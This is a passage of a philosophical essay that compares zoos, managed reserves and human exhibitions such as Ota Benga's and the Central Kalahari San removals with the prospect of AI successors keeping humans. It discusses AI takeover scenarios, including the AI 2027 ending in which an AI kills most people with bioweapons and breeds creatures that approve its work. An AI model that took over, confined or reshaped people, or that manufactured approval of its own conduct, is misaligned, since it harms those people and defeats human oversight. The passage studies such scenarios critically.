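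The zoo birds sang a shorter, simpler song than any in the wild. Crates, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *Conserving avian vocal culture*, trace it to how the programme began. Its founders, collected in 1995, were nestlings that had not yet learned to sing, and keepers moved young males into groups of their own age at about a month old. The young birds apparently learned from one another, and their adult song still resembled the babbling of juveniles. Females grew used to it. *Zoo-bred female birds prefer songs of zoo-bred males* reports that zoo-bred females were no more likely to enter an aviary for the zoo song than for the wild one, but those that did enter came closer and stayed longer for the zoo song. Nobody had selected for the song or the preference, and the programme's breeding records would not have shown either.

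Two wild males that joined the zoo in 2019 still sang the main song of the Blue Mountains, where most of the remaining wild birds live. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes three years of attempts to teach that song to the zoo's young birds. Those that heard only recordings, played from sunrise to sunset, never learned it. Neither did those that shared one tutor among a large group, partly because their own practising seems to have drowned him out. When the keepers put tutors with small groups, eight young males learned the song in the second year and 19 more in the third, some of them taught by earlier pupils. By the end, 42 per cent of the zoo's males sang it.

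By then the song had effectively disappeared from the wild, replaced by a version with half the syllables. *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) found that males singing the shorter version had become more likely to find mates as it spread. The zoo was therefore teaching a song that wild females might no longer prefer. Appleby and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they regard the short song as a symptom of the population's collapse and hope that released birds will bring the old one back. Their approach is reasonable, but the keepers are still deciding which of the species' songs is the proper one, and an AI that restored a human way of life would have to make the same kind of decision.

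Lost culture can sometimes regrow. Zebra finches whose ancestors had never heard an adult tutor returned to something like the wild song within four generations, according to Crates and colleagues. When schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together from the late 1970s, the children, who had no shared language, created a new one. If everyone who spoke Portuguese died, later generations would still talk, but they would speak Portuguese only if they learned it from what its speakers had left behind. People have an advantage over honeyeaters because they can learn a great deal from books and recordings, though the advantage is perhaps smaller for skills such as surgery or running a fair meeting.

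### Small populations and lost skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that a human population can lose skills simply because it is small. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had much simpler tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools, which the Tasmanians had stopped using by then.

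In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original by a typical amount, α, but they vary, with a spread of β, and now and then a learner surpasses the teacher. In a large population somebody is likely to do so in each generation, and then everyone copies that person. In a small one, the best copy may be worse than the original, and the skill declines. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

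−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners. A population can therefore maintain a skill only if α/β, a measure of how hard the skill is to copy, is below ln *N* + 0.577. For the 127 people who would satisfy a zoo's genetic target, the limit is about 5.4. For a million people it is about 14.4. So the larger population, which has nearly 8,000 times as many people, can sustain skills that are less than three times as hard to copy. If the model is right, numbers matter most when a population is very small.

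In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues reject the model. They argue that it links population to culture only under implausible conditions. For example, it assumes that learners can find and copy the best practitioner, whereas children in small societies learn many skills from their parents. They also argue that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Hunter-gatherers' tools seem to depend more on their environment than on their numbers, and people may give up a tool because they no longer need it. This criticism weakens Tasmania as evidence for the model, though a skill known to only three people can still be lost if they all die in one bad winter.

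An AI keeper could prevent skills from being lost by accident by recording them all and teaching them to anyone who asked. Disuse might then be the greater danger. If machines built the houses and treated the sick, few people would spend ten years learning to do either, and a population of a million could forget as much as one of a hundred. People who later wanted to live without the keeper would first have to learn these skills from it.

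### Altering the animal to fit the cage

Keepers could also change their captives on purpose. The philosopher Bernard Rollin used Aristotle's word *telos* for an animal's nature, the set of needs and interests that make a pig a pig, and argued that people who keep animals must respect it. A hen has a strong urge to build a nest, so a farmer who keeps her in a bare cage wrongs her by frustrating it. But in *The Frankenstein Syndrome* (1995), Rollin denied that the *telos* is sacred. He thought engineers would not wrong a hen if they could produce her without the urge to nest and she was content to lay in a cage. His condition was that altered animals should be no worse off than the animals they came from. He would have preferred to improve the housing, but if farmers were not going to do that, he thought it was better to alter the hen than to leave her frustrated.

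His argument has force because the altered hen never had the urge to nest, so she has not lost it, and without the alteration a different hen would have lived in her place. Critics have mostly replied with the harder case of hens born blind because of a genetic mutation, which the philosopher Paul Thompson discusses in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008). These hens seem to suffer less than sighted hens in crowded sheds, where birds peck one another. Many people feel sure that it would be wrong to breed blind hens for this reason, but it is hard to explain why if the hens do suffer less.

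Bernice Bovenkerk, Frans Brom and Babs van den Bergh suggest in *Brave New Birds* (2002) that the breeder violates the animal's integrity, or wholeness. This describes the reaction well, but it seems to need a standard for what a whole hen is, and Browning and Veit's doubts about species essences would apply to that standard. A better objection is that suffering is only part of welfare. A blind hen misses whatever pleasure hens get from seeing, and one with no urge to nest misses the satisfaction of nesting. If engineers removed enough capacities to make a very bad cage tolerable, the animal might have little left to enjoy. This objection also has limits, since Rollin could restrict his approval to changes that left an animal with more enjoyment overall.

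### People without music

The same problem arises for the people Yudkowsky and Soares imagine on the If Anyone Builds It website, who have had music or loneliness edited out. This is a thought experiment about an AI with odd tastes, not a claim that any AI plans such a thing.

People edited to live without music would lose a source of pleasure and not miss it, like the hen without the urge to nest. Removing loneliness would spare people pain, and many lonely people today would welcome that, but loneliness also makes people look for company. A keeper that wanted to house people separately would have a reason to remove it, and could then truthfully report that separation caused no distress.

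Cochrane's account of liberty has the unwelcome implication that if an AI bred people who could not form and revise their own aims, captivity in itself would not harm them, any more than it harms a horse. They might be well off for the kind of creature they were. Anyone who still thinks something is wrong must look beyond these people's welfare and ask why the AI made them instead of people who could choose.

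AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, takes the idea further in one of its two endings, a fictional account of how a race to build AI might go wrong. In it, an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors. By 2035 there are bioengineered human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", which sit all day in places like offices, look at readouts of the AI's work and excitedly approve of it. The AI made them because their approval satisfies some of its drives. Human genomes and brain scans remain in a memory bank.

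Jamieson's thin sense requires so little that a world whose only wolves were corgis would still have wolves, since many zoologists classify dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf. Corgis can have very good lives, but someone who wanted to save the wolf would not be satisfied with them. The office creatures are weaker evidence of human survival than corgis are of the wolf's, because the scenario does not say that they descend from people. We cannot judge from their enthusiasm whether the AI has done well, because it designed them to be enthusiastic.

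### What would have to continue

If preserving human genes were enough to preserve humanity, the memory bank in *AI 2027* would already have done so. Preserving culture is a more plausible requirement, but it can't mean preserving any particular culture. English speakers today can barely read *Beowulf*, yet few think their people died out. A keeper could also maintain a culture from outside by correcting children whenever they drifted from it, as zoo staff corrected the honeyeaters. That would preserve more than genes, but the people would be no freer to change their way of life than those in the town kept as it was in 2026.

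The best candidate for a standard is whether people can change by their own choices, but it can't require them to choose every change, because nobody chose most of the changes in human history. Pronunciation drifts without a plan, and some herding peoples evolved the ability to digest milk as adults without knowing it. Free societies constantly change like this, so a change in a kept population is not in itself an objection to its keeper. The standard should be whether an outside power sets the direction of change, and whether people who notice a change and dislike it can resist or reverse it.

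Governments have sometimes decided how other peoples' cultures would change. From the nineteenth century until the 1990s, Canada's residential schools took Indigenous children from their families, and many schools punished them for speaking their own languages. Many of the children also suffered abuse or died. But the policy would have been wrong even if the schools had fed and treated every child well, because the government had decided on the children's behalf that their way of life should end. Their grandparents' cultures had been changing too, as all cultures do, but that would not have been a reasonable defence of the policy.

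Parents also shape children who have not agreed to it, but those children grow up, can reject much of what they learned, and later have the same influence over their own children. If an AI successor controlled both education and genes, no human generation would ever get to shape the next.

On this view, it could matter a great deal who made an alteration, even if the results were identical. Suppose people discussed loneliness for a century and then chose to edit it out of their children, while elsewhere an AI made the same edit to people it kept. The two groups might have the same genomes and live in much the same way, but only the first would have directed its own change. Similarly, a forced marriage can look much like a chosen one from outside. A free choice could still be disastrous, though. If people edited out their children's ability to question how they lived, they would be using their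 power to direct their own change in a way that permanently took that power from their descendants.

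## Being kept on display

In this section, display means arranging all or part of a life for onlookers. Keepers set the living conditions of both a regent honeyeater in a breeding aviary and a giraffe in a city zoo, but only the giraffe's keepers need the public to see it. They may build its paddock around a viewing platform, feed it at an advertised hour and shut it out of its house until closing time.

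A fox crossing a garden is not on display, even if people watch it from a window, because nobody has arranged its behaviour for them. Studying an animal is also different from displaying it. A biologist who follows a wolf pack wants to know what the wolves do anyway, and wolves that performed for her would spoil her results. The same individual can still be both displayed and studied. At the 1904 World's Fair in St Louis, the organisers showed a group of Central African men to the public, and academics measured them when the public was away, as the museum curator Emily Kubota recounts in *Ota Benga (Mbye Otabenga)*.

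By this definition, display does not require a cage, and someone can be on display without knowing it. Being on display can also be harmless, as it is for most actors.

### Objections to displaying animals

The critic John Berger, in *Why Look at Animals?* (1980), thought that people once came to know themselves partly by meeting the eyes of the animals they lived among. Industrial society removed most animals from daily life and replaced them with zoos, toys and pictures. People go to the zoo to meet animals, but Berger called the zoo "a monument to the impossibility of such encounters" (quoted in Salon's *Not all animals have a use*, 2017). Adults remember the animals as livelier, and children find them lethargic and dull.

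*Why not look at animals?* (Pick, 2015) draws on Jonathan Burt's criticisms of Berger's history. Berger never dates the age of real encounters with animals, and his example is a peasant who is fond of his pig and glad to salt away its pork. The pig was not obviously better off than a zoo giraffe. Burt also points out that Britain began passing animal welfare laws in the nineteenth century, when Berger thinks people were losing touch with animals.

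Berger's complaint is mainly about what the visitor misses. Tafalla says more about the animals in *The Aesthetic Appreciation of Animals in Zoological Parks*, arguing that zoos impose their own story on them, which prevents visitors from appreciating the animals on their own terms. People on display could tell onlookers that the story was wrong, though the onlookers might not listen. Berger was wary of such comparisons. He saw something in common between zoos and ghettos, prisons and concentration camps, but thought it "too easy and too evasive" to use the zoo as a symbol.

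Jamieson thinks zoos give visitors "a false sense of our place in the natural order", because the means of confinement mark people off from animals and suggest that animals are there at our pleasure. He counts this against zoos even more than the damage captivity does to animals' health, because he believes that morality, and perhaps our survival, require us to live as one species among many. He offers little evidence that zoos have this effect. The visitors Ludwig studied in Buffalo most often called the animals cute, funny-looking, lazy, dirty, weird or strange, but people might say the same about animals in a nature film.

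Keeping people on display would teach AI successors that their greater power entitled them to arrange people's lives. That lesson would be false, even though they would be right to think themselves more powerful than the people they kept.

Gruen's objection is that we violate animals' dignity when we project our own tastes onto them and prevent them from controlling their lives, even if they don't obviously suffer. Her essay for the National Humanities Center quotes Suzanne Cataldi's account of a visit to the Moscow Circus, where bears in clown collars held balloons in the lobby and a bear in a frilly apron tottered round the ring on its hind legs, pushing a toy baby carriage. Cataldi found the bears comical but also felt embarrassed for them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would say that an animal's dignity depends on its chance to do what is characteristic of its species, but Gruen has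 doubts about "natural functions" of this kind.

In a passage that Pick quotes, Gruen compares dignity to the fragility of a glass, which nobody thinks about until a careless person picks up the glass. Likewise, the question of a bear's dignity may come up only once people have power over the bear, and the answer does not depend on whether the bear cares.

Someone who equates welfare with how life feels, as Browning and Veit do, will ask what the bear has lost. Perhaps it has lost nothing and the trainer has still wronged it. Most people would accept that nurses who dressed an unconscious patient as a clown and sold tickets would wrong him even if he never found out. But the patient would have minded had he known, whereas a bear probably could never mind looking ridiculous. Gruen's view is therefore easier to defend for people than for bears, and it implies that AI successors could wrong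 people by making a spectacle of them, even without causing any distress.

### Whether seeing animals makes people care

Defenders of zoos reply that people protect what they have seen. The cover text of Gray's book says that well-run zoos teach visitors about the difficulties animals face in the wild and help them think about what they can do. If that is true, keeping a few animals on display might help many others a great deal.

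In *Disposable captives* (2014), Gruen mentions a study suggesting that people learn about biodiversity by visiting zoos. Critics of the study replied that the increase in understanding was small and did not show that visits helped conservation. Later surveys have also tended to find modest gains in what visitors know or say they intend to do, but few have followed people long enough to show whether their behavior changes. Visitors also choose to come, and many already care about animals, so researchers would need to compare them with similar people who did not visit to find out whether the visit made the difference.

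Even if visitors do learn from zoos, the animals may not have to be displayed in the usual way. A visitor might learn as much from a large enclosure where the animals could hide, although she might also go home without seeing any. Gruen thinks that a zoo visit gives the onlooker, often a child, a feeling of "dominant distance" from the animals. A child could leave with both that feeling and a wish to save giraffes, and surveys of knowledge would not measure either.

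### Ota Benga

In September 1906 the Bronx Zoo exhibited Ota Benga, a young man from Central Africa, in its monkey house. The zoo's director was Hornaday, who sent the bison to their refuge the following year.

Samuel Verner, a businessman and former missionary, had first brought Ota Benga to the United States for the St Louis fair. Verner gave conflicting accounts of how he acquired him, and in one he boasted of paying only five dollars' worth of goods. The journalist Pamela Newkirk, in *Caged Congolese teen* (2020), says Ota Benga may have been only 12 or 13 when Verner took him in 1904. The zoo's sign gave his age as 23.

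According to American Heritage's *The Man in the Zoo*, the cage was strewn with bones to make Ota Benga seem savage. He wove mats, shot arrows at a bale of hay and, late in the day, played with an orangutan that the keepers had let in. Mental Floss' *In 1906, the Bronx Zoo Put a Black Man on Display* adds that keepers persuaded him to rush at the bars and bare his teeth, which had been filed to points. Newspapers called the teeth a sign of cannibalism, though filing was common among his people. Up to 40,000 visitors came in a day.

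The Reverend James Gordon, who led a group of Black Baptist ministers, said that his race was "depressed enough without exhibiting one of us with the apes". He also objected that the exhibit promoted Darwin's theory. According to the website of the documentary *Human Zoos* (2018), the *New York Times* answered that evolution was no more debatable than the multiplication table. The newspaper was right about evolution, but that did not justify the cage. R. S. MacArthur, another minister, complained that Americans sent missionaries to Africa and then brought an African to New York "to brutalize him".

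Hornaday couldn't understand the fuss, and told a reporter that Ota Benga had one of the best rooms in the primate house. The *Times* thought Ota Benga was probably enjoying himself and called it absurd to "make moan" over a humiliation it considered imaginary. It also argued that students of ethnology could learn from studying people like him. Zoos still defend themselves by pointing to good housing, apparent contentment and educational value. Those defences may have some force for a gorilla, but they were irrelevant here because the zoo was exhibiting a person.

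After the ministers threatened legal action, Hornaday let Ota Benga out to walk in the grounds. Crowds followed him, jeering, and some people tripped him or poked him in the ribs, so he was still on display outside the cage. He spoke little English. He wounded one visitor with an arrow and threatened a keeper with a knife. When Hornaday wrote to Verner about these outbursts, Verner suggested a sedative. On 28 September, Ota Benga left for an orphanage that Gordon ran in Brooklyn.

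In 1910 Ota Benga moved to Lynchburg, Virginia, where he attended a Black seminary, worked in a tobacco factory and taught local boys to hunt and fish. Kubota writes that Benga always hoped to return to the Congo but realized when the First World War began that he could not. He took his own life in March 1916. He had lost his family and his home before he reached the zoo, so blaming his death on the display alone would be too simple.

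Newkirk found a letter from 1906 in which zoo officials, facing criticism, discussed claiming that Ota Benga had been an employee. The *Times* repeated that story when he died, although it had published a dozen articles about the exhibition. Jacobs reports in *Racist incident from Bronx Zoo's past draws apology* that the Wildlife Conservation Society, which runs the zoo, issued its first formal apology in July 2020. Its president, Cristián Samper, condemned the treatment of Ota Benga and the racist writings of two of the society's founders, and the society put its records of the case online.

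In its apology, the society says that the display lasted "several days", but Newkirk objects that it lasted 20. She also faults the society for leaving out Hornaday, but the published statement names him as the leader of the officials responsible.

The Bronx exhibit was part of a much wider practice. The writer Nadifa Mohamed describes crowds in theatres, parks and zoos watching Cherokees, Zulus, Inuit and others perform an imitation of their daily lives. At St Louis the exhibits included Ainu from Japan and Igorot from the Philippines, which the United States had recently taken over. American Heritage reports that President Theodore Roosevelt wanted the Igorot to wear trousers, to reassure visitors who still doubted that acquiring the islands was wise. The organisers kept them in loincloths, but in either case other people were deciding how the Igorot would appear to Americans.

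### Whether being interesting would protect people

In 1974 William Bridges, the zoo's curator emeritus, wrote that whatever had happened to Ota Benga was "done with the best of intentions", because he was "interesting to the New York public". Elon Musk has since suggested that AI might spare humanity because it finds us interesting.

Musk made the argument in July 2023 while discussing his new company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting than we are. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a post written against the idea, quotes him at more length. Musk wanted an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible, and he expected that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because humans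 are interesting.

Humanity would have to be more interesting than anything else a superintelligence could turn the Earth into, perhaps a society of other AI systems, and not just more interesting than asteroids. Musk himself had given a reason for doubt in an earlier interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, when he warned that humans pushed other primates into a very small habitat after becoming smarter than them. Gorillas and chimpanzees are among the animals that interest people most, but that interest did not save most of their forests.

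Even if interest did give an AI a reason to keep people, it would be a reason to preserve whatever was interesting about them, which might not be good for them. A historian may find the Thirty Years War more interesting than a peaceful century in the same villages, though she would much rather have lived in the peaceful one. A curious AI might let a feud continue to see how it ended, or separate twins at birth to compare them. The Bronx Zoo's keepers added bones and an orangutan to Ota Benga's display to make him more interesting, not to benefit him.

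A keeper interested in people also need not be interested in everyone. It might learn most of what it wanted to know from a few thousand people, or from recordings, just as a keeper that cared only about genes could keep frozen cells. It might also lose interest once it could predict what people would do.

The argument is strongest on freedom. People who make their own decisions are probably more informative than people following a keeper's instructions, so a curious AI would have some reason to let them run their own affairs. A breeding target gives a keeper no such reason. But curiosity would protect freedom only where the AI found it interesting to watch, and it would give the AI no reason to prevent a famine.

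It isn't clear how much Musk still values human survival. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thinks Musk no longer seems very concerned about it as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent, but this is a critic's interpretation.

### Watchers who stay hidden

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that we may see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere because advanced civilisations have set us aside in something like a wilderness area or a zoo. Such civilisations might be common, but we would never find them, because they would not want us to and would have the technology to prevent it.

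The people in Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario know that they are in a zoo, whereas in Ball's zoo we would live exactly as we do now. By the definition above, we would not be on display, because the observers would have arranged their own behaviour to leave ours alone, as a careful biologist does with wolves. Truman Burbank is also unaware of his audience, but he is on display because the producers arrange his life for it.

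The line is harder to draw if the observers could easily help. If they let a plague run because stopping it would reveal their presence, they would be putting their secrecy ahead of our lives, but they would not have arranged the plague. If they let it run because epidemics were entertaining to watch, they would be treating people's deaths as part of a show. That seems close enough to count as display, even though they had done nothing.

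Being watched can be objectionable even when nobody interferes. Pick describes film-makers who used aerial technology to record elusive Arctic whales and justified it by saying it did not disturb the animals. They apparently never asked whether they should film the whales at all. One biologist who fitted grouse with radio transmitters said that each bird then became "a data machine" in his mind. Pick argues that animals are entitled to a kind of privacy, which limits what people may look at. It is unclear how this privacy benefits a whale that never notices the camera. People, however, care deeply about who sees them grieving or making love, and many would feel wronged to learn that Ball's observers had been watching, even if nothing else in their lives had changed.

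### Consent and control over the terms

The staff of a living-history village wear old-fashioned clothes and churn butter in front of school parties, and normally nobody wrongs them by putting them on display. The people exhibited at the St Louis fair also wore traditional dress and did traditional things beside their own huts. But the village staff applied for their jobs, can complain if a visitor insults them, and go home at the end of the day. When the weather turned cold at the fair and the Central Africans took shelter inside, visitors threw bricks through the windows to drive them out again. One of the Central Africans told a reporter that Americans treated them like pet monkeys, laughing and poking umbrellas in their faces.

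The officials who thought of calling Ota Benga an employee evidently understood that consent matters, since a man who had taken a job would look much less like an exhibit. But a person has to consent to what actually happens to him. American Heritage, reviewing a book co-written by Verner's grandson, says that Ota Benga insisted on going back to America with Verner in 1906. Newkirk rejects the book's portrayal of the two men as friends. Even if Ota Benga did choose the journey, that didn't mean he had agreed to share a cage with an orangutan.

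Someone who has agreed to perform also needs continuing control over the terms. She should be able to refuse a particular act, withdraw somewhere private and stop altogether without losing her food or home. Otherwise one agreement, perhaps made in ignorance, could commit her to whatever the audience wanted next. She should also have some say in how the exhibitor presents her, unlike Ota Benga, who could do nothing about the sign or the bones.

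With all this, the performer is wronged much less, but other people may still have a complaint. Gordon was speaking for his race, not just for Ota Benga. If Ota Benga had been a well-paid actor who enjoyed playing a savage, white visitors could still have gone home with the same contempt for Black New Yorkers, and he could not have consented to that on their behalf. Jamieson's objection also still applies, because it concerns what onlookers learn.

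A human village that AI successors kept on display could be tolerable if its inhabitants had chosen the work, could close their shutters whenever they liked, and would be fed just as well if they never reopened them. Their children would not have chosen it, so they would need to live out of view until they were old enough to decide. Ota Benga was able to refuse viewers for a while. In 1907 a newspaper reported that people who came to the orphanage to see him left disappointed, because he had refused to be looked at since his time in the monkey house.

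## Whether a reserve is different from a zoo

The Kgalagadi Transfrontier Park, which spans the border between Botswana and South Africa, has no rivers, so its rangers pump groundwater for the animals to drink. They also maintain an electric fence to keep the wildlife inside. Nomcebo Tshabalala, who works there, adds in the Mail & Guardian's *Top ranger Nomcebo Tshabalala is SANParks torchbearer for women* (2026) that tourists like to see the animals gather at the water points. People confine these animals, supply their water and come to look at them, yet few of us would call the park a zoo, since its lions still hunt and choose their own mates.

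AI successors might keep people in a similar way, giving them an enormous territory, staying out of sight and leaving daily life alone. Whether this would be much better than a zoo depends on which differences between a zoo and a reserve matter to the people inside.

### Five points of comparison

A self-governing territory is land whose inhabitants make their own rules. The table compares it with three places that somebody else runs.

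| | Zoo | Sanctuary | Managed reserve | Self-governing territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | An enclosure, usually far smaller than a wild range | Often a larger enclosure | Room for most animals to find their own food | The land the inhabitants live on |
| Freedom to leave | None | None, though many residents could not survive outside | Often none, because of fences or danger outside | Inhabitants may leave and come back |
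| Control of reproduction | Keepers plan it | Keepers usually prevent it | Mostly the animals, with some culling or contraception | The inhabitants |
| Who makes the rules | The keepers | The keepers, for the residents' sake | The managers or the government | The inhabitants |
| Who can change the boundary | The keepers | The keepers | The government | Nobody, without the inhabitants' consent |

These are typical cases, and real places often mix them. A small fenced reserve may be little more than a large zoo enclosure, and some territories govern themselves in most matters while a national government decides the rest.

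A good reserve differs from a zoo mainly in space and reproduction. If Cochrane is right that liberty matters to most animals only as a means to other goods, such a reserve may give a zebra everything it needs. The zebra is no worse off for having a ministry write the rules, though it will be if the ministry later sells half the land. People in a reserve would face that danger too, but they would have lost something even if the land were never sold, because they could have made the rules themselves.

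### Wild animals as sovereign communities

In *Zoopolis* (2011), the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that all animals have a right not to be harmed or killed for our benefit, and further rights that depend on their relationship to human society. They think domesticated animals should be our fellow citizens, and animals that live among us without being tame, such as city pigeons, should have a secure right of residence. Even wild animals should have something like a self-governing territory, with sovereignty over the places where they live.

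In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), a reply to their critics, Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that a right protects an important interest against a standard threat. Sovereignty protects a community's interest in a way of life tied to a particular territory against conquest, colonisation, displacement and foreign rule. They argue that wild animals have this interest too, often more strongly than people. A swift fox adapted to the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan cannot move elsewhere when farmers plough up the prairie. Donaldson and Kymlicka would therefore recognise whole habitats as sovereign, and people would have to stop extending their settlements, roads and mines into them. The human population could grow only as far as the land we already use could sustain it.

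Cochrane objects that nobody, human or animal, may claim exclusive possession of a territory, because everyone has a right to move freely across the globe. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that this would leave wild animals worse off, since a fox would gain the right to enter Chicago but lose the right to keep developers off the prairie. They add that European colonisers appealed to free movement to justify taking land in the Americas. Their reply is convincing about the fox, but it doesn't show that free movement is unimportant to beings who want to travel.

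Cochrane and the philosopher Oscar Horta also doubt that lions and gazelles form a community that could govern itself. Donaldson and Kymlicka think sovereignty exists to protect interests, so a community doesn't have to cooperate well to qualify for it. The citizens of human states may also dislike one another and share little except a need for the same land. That explains why lions and gazelles might both benefit from sovereignty, but not how they would exercise it. Human citizens who disagree can still reach a decision that binds them all, but gazelles can't negotiate with lions. In *Political Animals?*, a review of *Zoopolis*, Grandjean (2014) makes the related objection that animals lack the responsibility and accountability that citizenship requires.

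Horta's other objection is that wild animals suffer a permanent humanitarian catastrophe, in which so many starve or are eaten that their communities resemble failed states. He thinks we should intervene. Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that in species that produce huge numbers of young, many animals have little chance of flourishing in nature. They would allow people to distract a predator that was about to strike, or to stop a plague that threatened a whole ecosystem. But to end predation altogether, managers would have to give each species its own compartment and food supply and control its movement and breeding, which would turn nature into a zoo.

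They compare this with how we treat countries. Murder rates in some Latin American and African countries are almost 100 times those in some East Asian ones, yet we would not let Japan declare Honduras a failed state and take it over to make Hondurans safer. Hondurans also have an interest in running their own lives. This argument is stronger for Hondurans than for herring, but it is the one people would need if an AI successor proposed to take over their government because it could prevent more murders.

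Donaldson and Kymlicka accept some paternalism. For example, we may hold a drunk man back from a cliff because he soon gets his freedom back. They also support sanctuaries for domesticated animals, where a former farm animal can choose its company and learn to rely less on people. But moving wild animals into the same sanctuaries would restrict them and gradually make them dependent.

### Sovereignty and protection

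In *Wild Animal Protectorates* (2022), Hooley argues that calling wild animals sovereign stretches the word too far and hides how much human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming those animals. He would make wild areas protectorates, modelled on weaker states that a stronger state protects.

Protection and sovereignty can look identical while everyone agrees, but they require different actions when the stronger party thinks the weaker one is making a mistake. Suppose a disease breaks out in a reserve and outsiders have a vaccine. A protector need only decide whether vaccination would do more good than harm. An outsider who recognises the inhabitants as sovereign has to ask them, and must usually accept a refusal.

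We can't ask foxes what they want, but Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that wild animals show it by avoiding people and trying to escape from captivity. This behavior is good evidence that they want us to keep away, and much weaker evidence about where a border should run or whether to vaccinate. People would decide those questions, so Hooley's term seems more accurate for animals, even if the protection were as strict as Donaldson and Kymlicka want. Humans can be fully sovereign because they can say no and give their reasons.

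### A park for people and bison

The painter George Catlin proposed a reserve for people and animals after travelling up the Missouri River in 1832. He feared that the bison and the Native peoples of the Plains would disappear together, and he wanted the United States government to preserve them in "a nation's Park, containing man and beast". He imagined visitors coming for centuries to see Native Americans in traditional dress riding among the herds.

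Catlin admired the people he painted, and his park would have been large and would have protected them from settlers who were taking their land. But he imagined it from the visitors' point of view. If young people in the park had wanted to wear trousers and use a printing press, somebody would have had to stop them, or the park would no longer have served its purpose. The way of life he wanted to preserve was fairly recent, since the Plains peoples had acquired horses only after Europeans brought them to the Americas.

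Catlin's park would have kept Native people in it as part of the scenery. When Congress created Yellowstone National Park in 1872, it set the land aside for visitors instead, and within about a decade officials had removed the Shoshone families who lived there. Under either plan, the government would have decided whether Native people stayed on the land.

### The Central Kalahari Game Reserve

The Central Kalahari Game Reserve in Botswana covers about 52,000 square kilometres, making it larger than Denmark. San people, whom others in Botswana usually call Basarwa, lived there by hunting and gathering long before it became a reserve.

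People still disagree about why Britain, which then ruled Botswana, created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1961. George Silberbauer, the official responsible for surveying the San, wanted to protect the land and game they depended on. By most accounts, officials made it a game reserve because the law did not provide for a reserve for people. In *CKGR Mission Faces Political Reversal Risk*, Pheage reports that Andy Chebanne, a scholar of San communities, also says Britain set up such territories because it feared the San could lose their land and legal protection after independence. Margaret Nasha, the minister in charge of the later removals, maintains that the reserve's primary purpose was to protect wildlife. Its legal designation as a game reserve supports her view, but the history gives more support to Chebanne's.

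Botswana's government moved residents out of the reserve in 1997 and again in 2002, according to *Notes on the outcome of the ruling*, a blog post about the later court case. In January 2002 it stopped providing water, food and health services to the people who remained. It then relocated them outside the reserve and restricted their return, according to InforMEA's summary of *Roy Sesana v The Attorney General of the Republic of Botswana* (2006).

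Nasha still defends the decision in Pheage's *Nasha Warns Boko Over CKGR Costs*. She told the Botswana Gazette that roads, clinics and schools were prohibitively expensive in such a remote place and that children there were growing up without an education. She is glad to see some of them graduate from university. Roy Sesana, the San activist who led the court case, answers in the same article that the government routinely pays for services elsewhere in the country and should not treat his people differently. The benefit of education and the problem of cost were both real, and they are reasons to build a good school outside the reserve and invite families to move near it. But they don't explain why people who preferred to stay, with or without services, should need a permit to go home.

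*Roy Sesana, Keiwa Setlhobogwa and Others v the Attorney General* began with an application to the High Court of Botswana on 19 February 2002, according to the judgment. It became the longest and most expensive case in the country's history. On 13 December 2006, two of the three judges ruled for the San. The court held that the San had lawfully occupied their land and that the government had deprived them of it "forcibly or wrongly and without their consent", as quoted in The Namibian's *Botswana Bushmen win eviction case*. It also held that refusing to let them enter without a permit was unconstitutional.

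The court also upheld the residents' right to hunt and gather. According to *Botswana* (2006), a press release from the campaign group Survival International, Justice Phumaphi said the government was in effect condemning the residents to starve by refusing to let them hunt. But the government did not have to restore the services, and the court saw no grounds for the claim that officials had cleared the land for diamond mining, according to Mines and Communities' *Botswana Bushmen win court case about land*. The dissenting judge, Maruping Dibotelo, would have dismissed the case.

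The next day the government accepted the ruling but attached conditions likely to frustrate the return, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Botswana govt gets tough on Bushmen returning home* (2006). *Days of Basarwa in CKGR numbered* (Charles, 2022) reports that barely a week before the judgment, Botswana had amended its constitution to repeal a key clause, without the judges' knowledge. President Duma Boko, who represented the San as a lawyer before taking office, says the constitution had recognised their free movement within the reserve before the case, according to the government's Daily News. Although the residents could take the state to court, the state could change the law their case relied on.

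People had won the right to live in a semi-desert, but the government would not let them use a borehole there. In 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that they could use the one at Mothomelo and sink others, and called the refusal of water degrading treatment. In another case, a family waited nearly three years for government permission to bury Pitseng Gaoberekwe on his ancestral land, which came in December 2024. Pheage recounts both cases in *Sesana*.

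The reserve's elephants also depend on people for water. At least 41 died there in 2026, after damaged infrastructure left them without water for a long time, according to a preliminary government assessment (AFP, *41 elephants die of suspected thirst in Botswana reserve*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Post-mortem examinations had not yet confirmed the cause. The elephants had thousands of square kilometres to walk in, but if the assessment is right, they died because a water system that people controlled had failed.

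### Returning the land

Boko's government now intends to return all 52,000 square kilometres to Indigenous communities. He calls it the largest structured return of land rights to an Indigenous population within any protected area in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Botswana*. Michael Taylor, who directs Anthropos Africa, says the government approved a plan in September 2026 under which the communities would receive legally protected rights and help care for the reserve, which would keep its conservation status, according to UA.News' *Botswana honors Indigenous rights activist Roy Sesana*.

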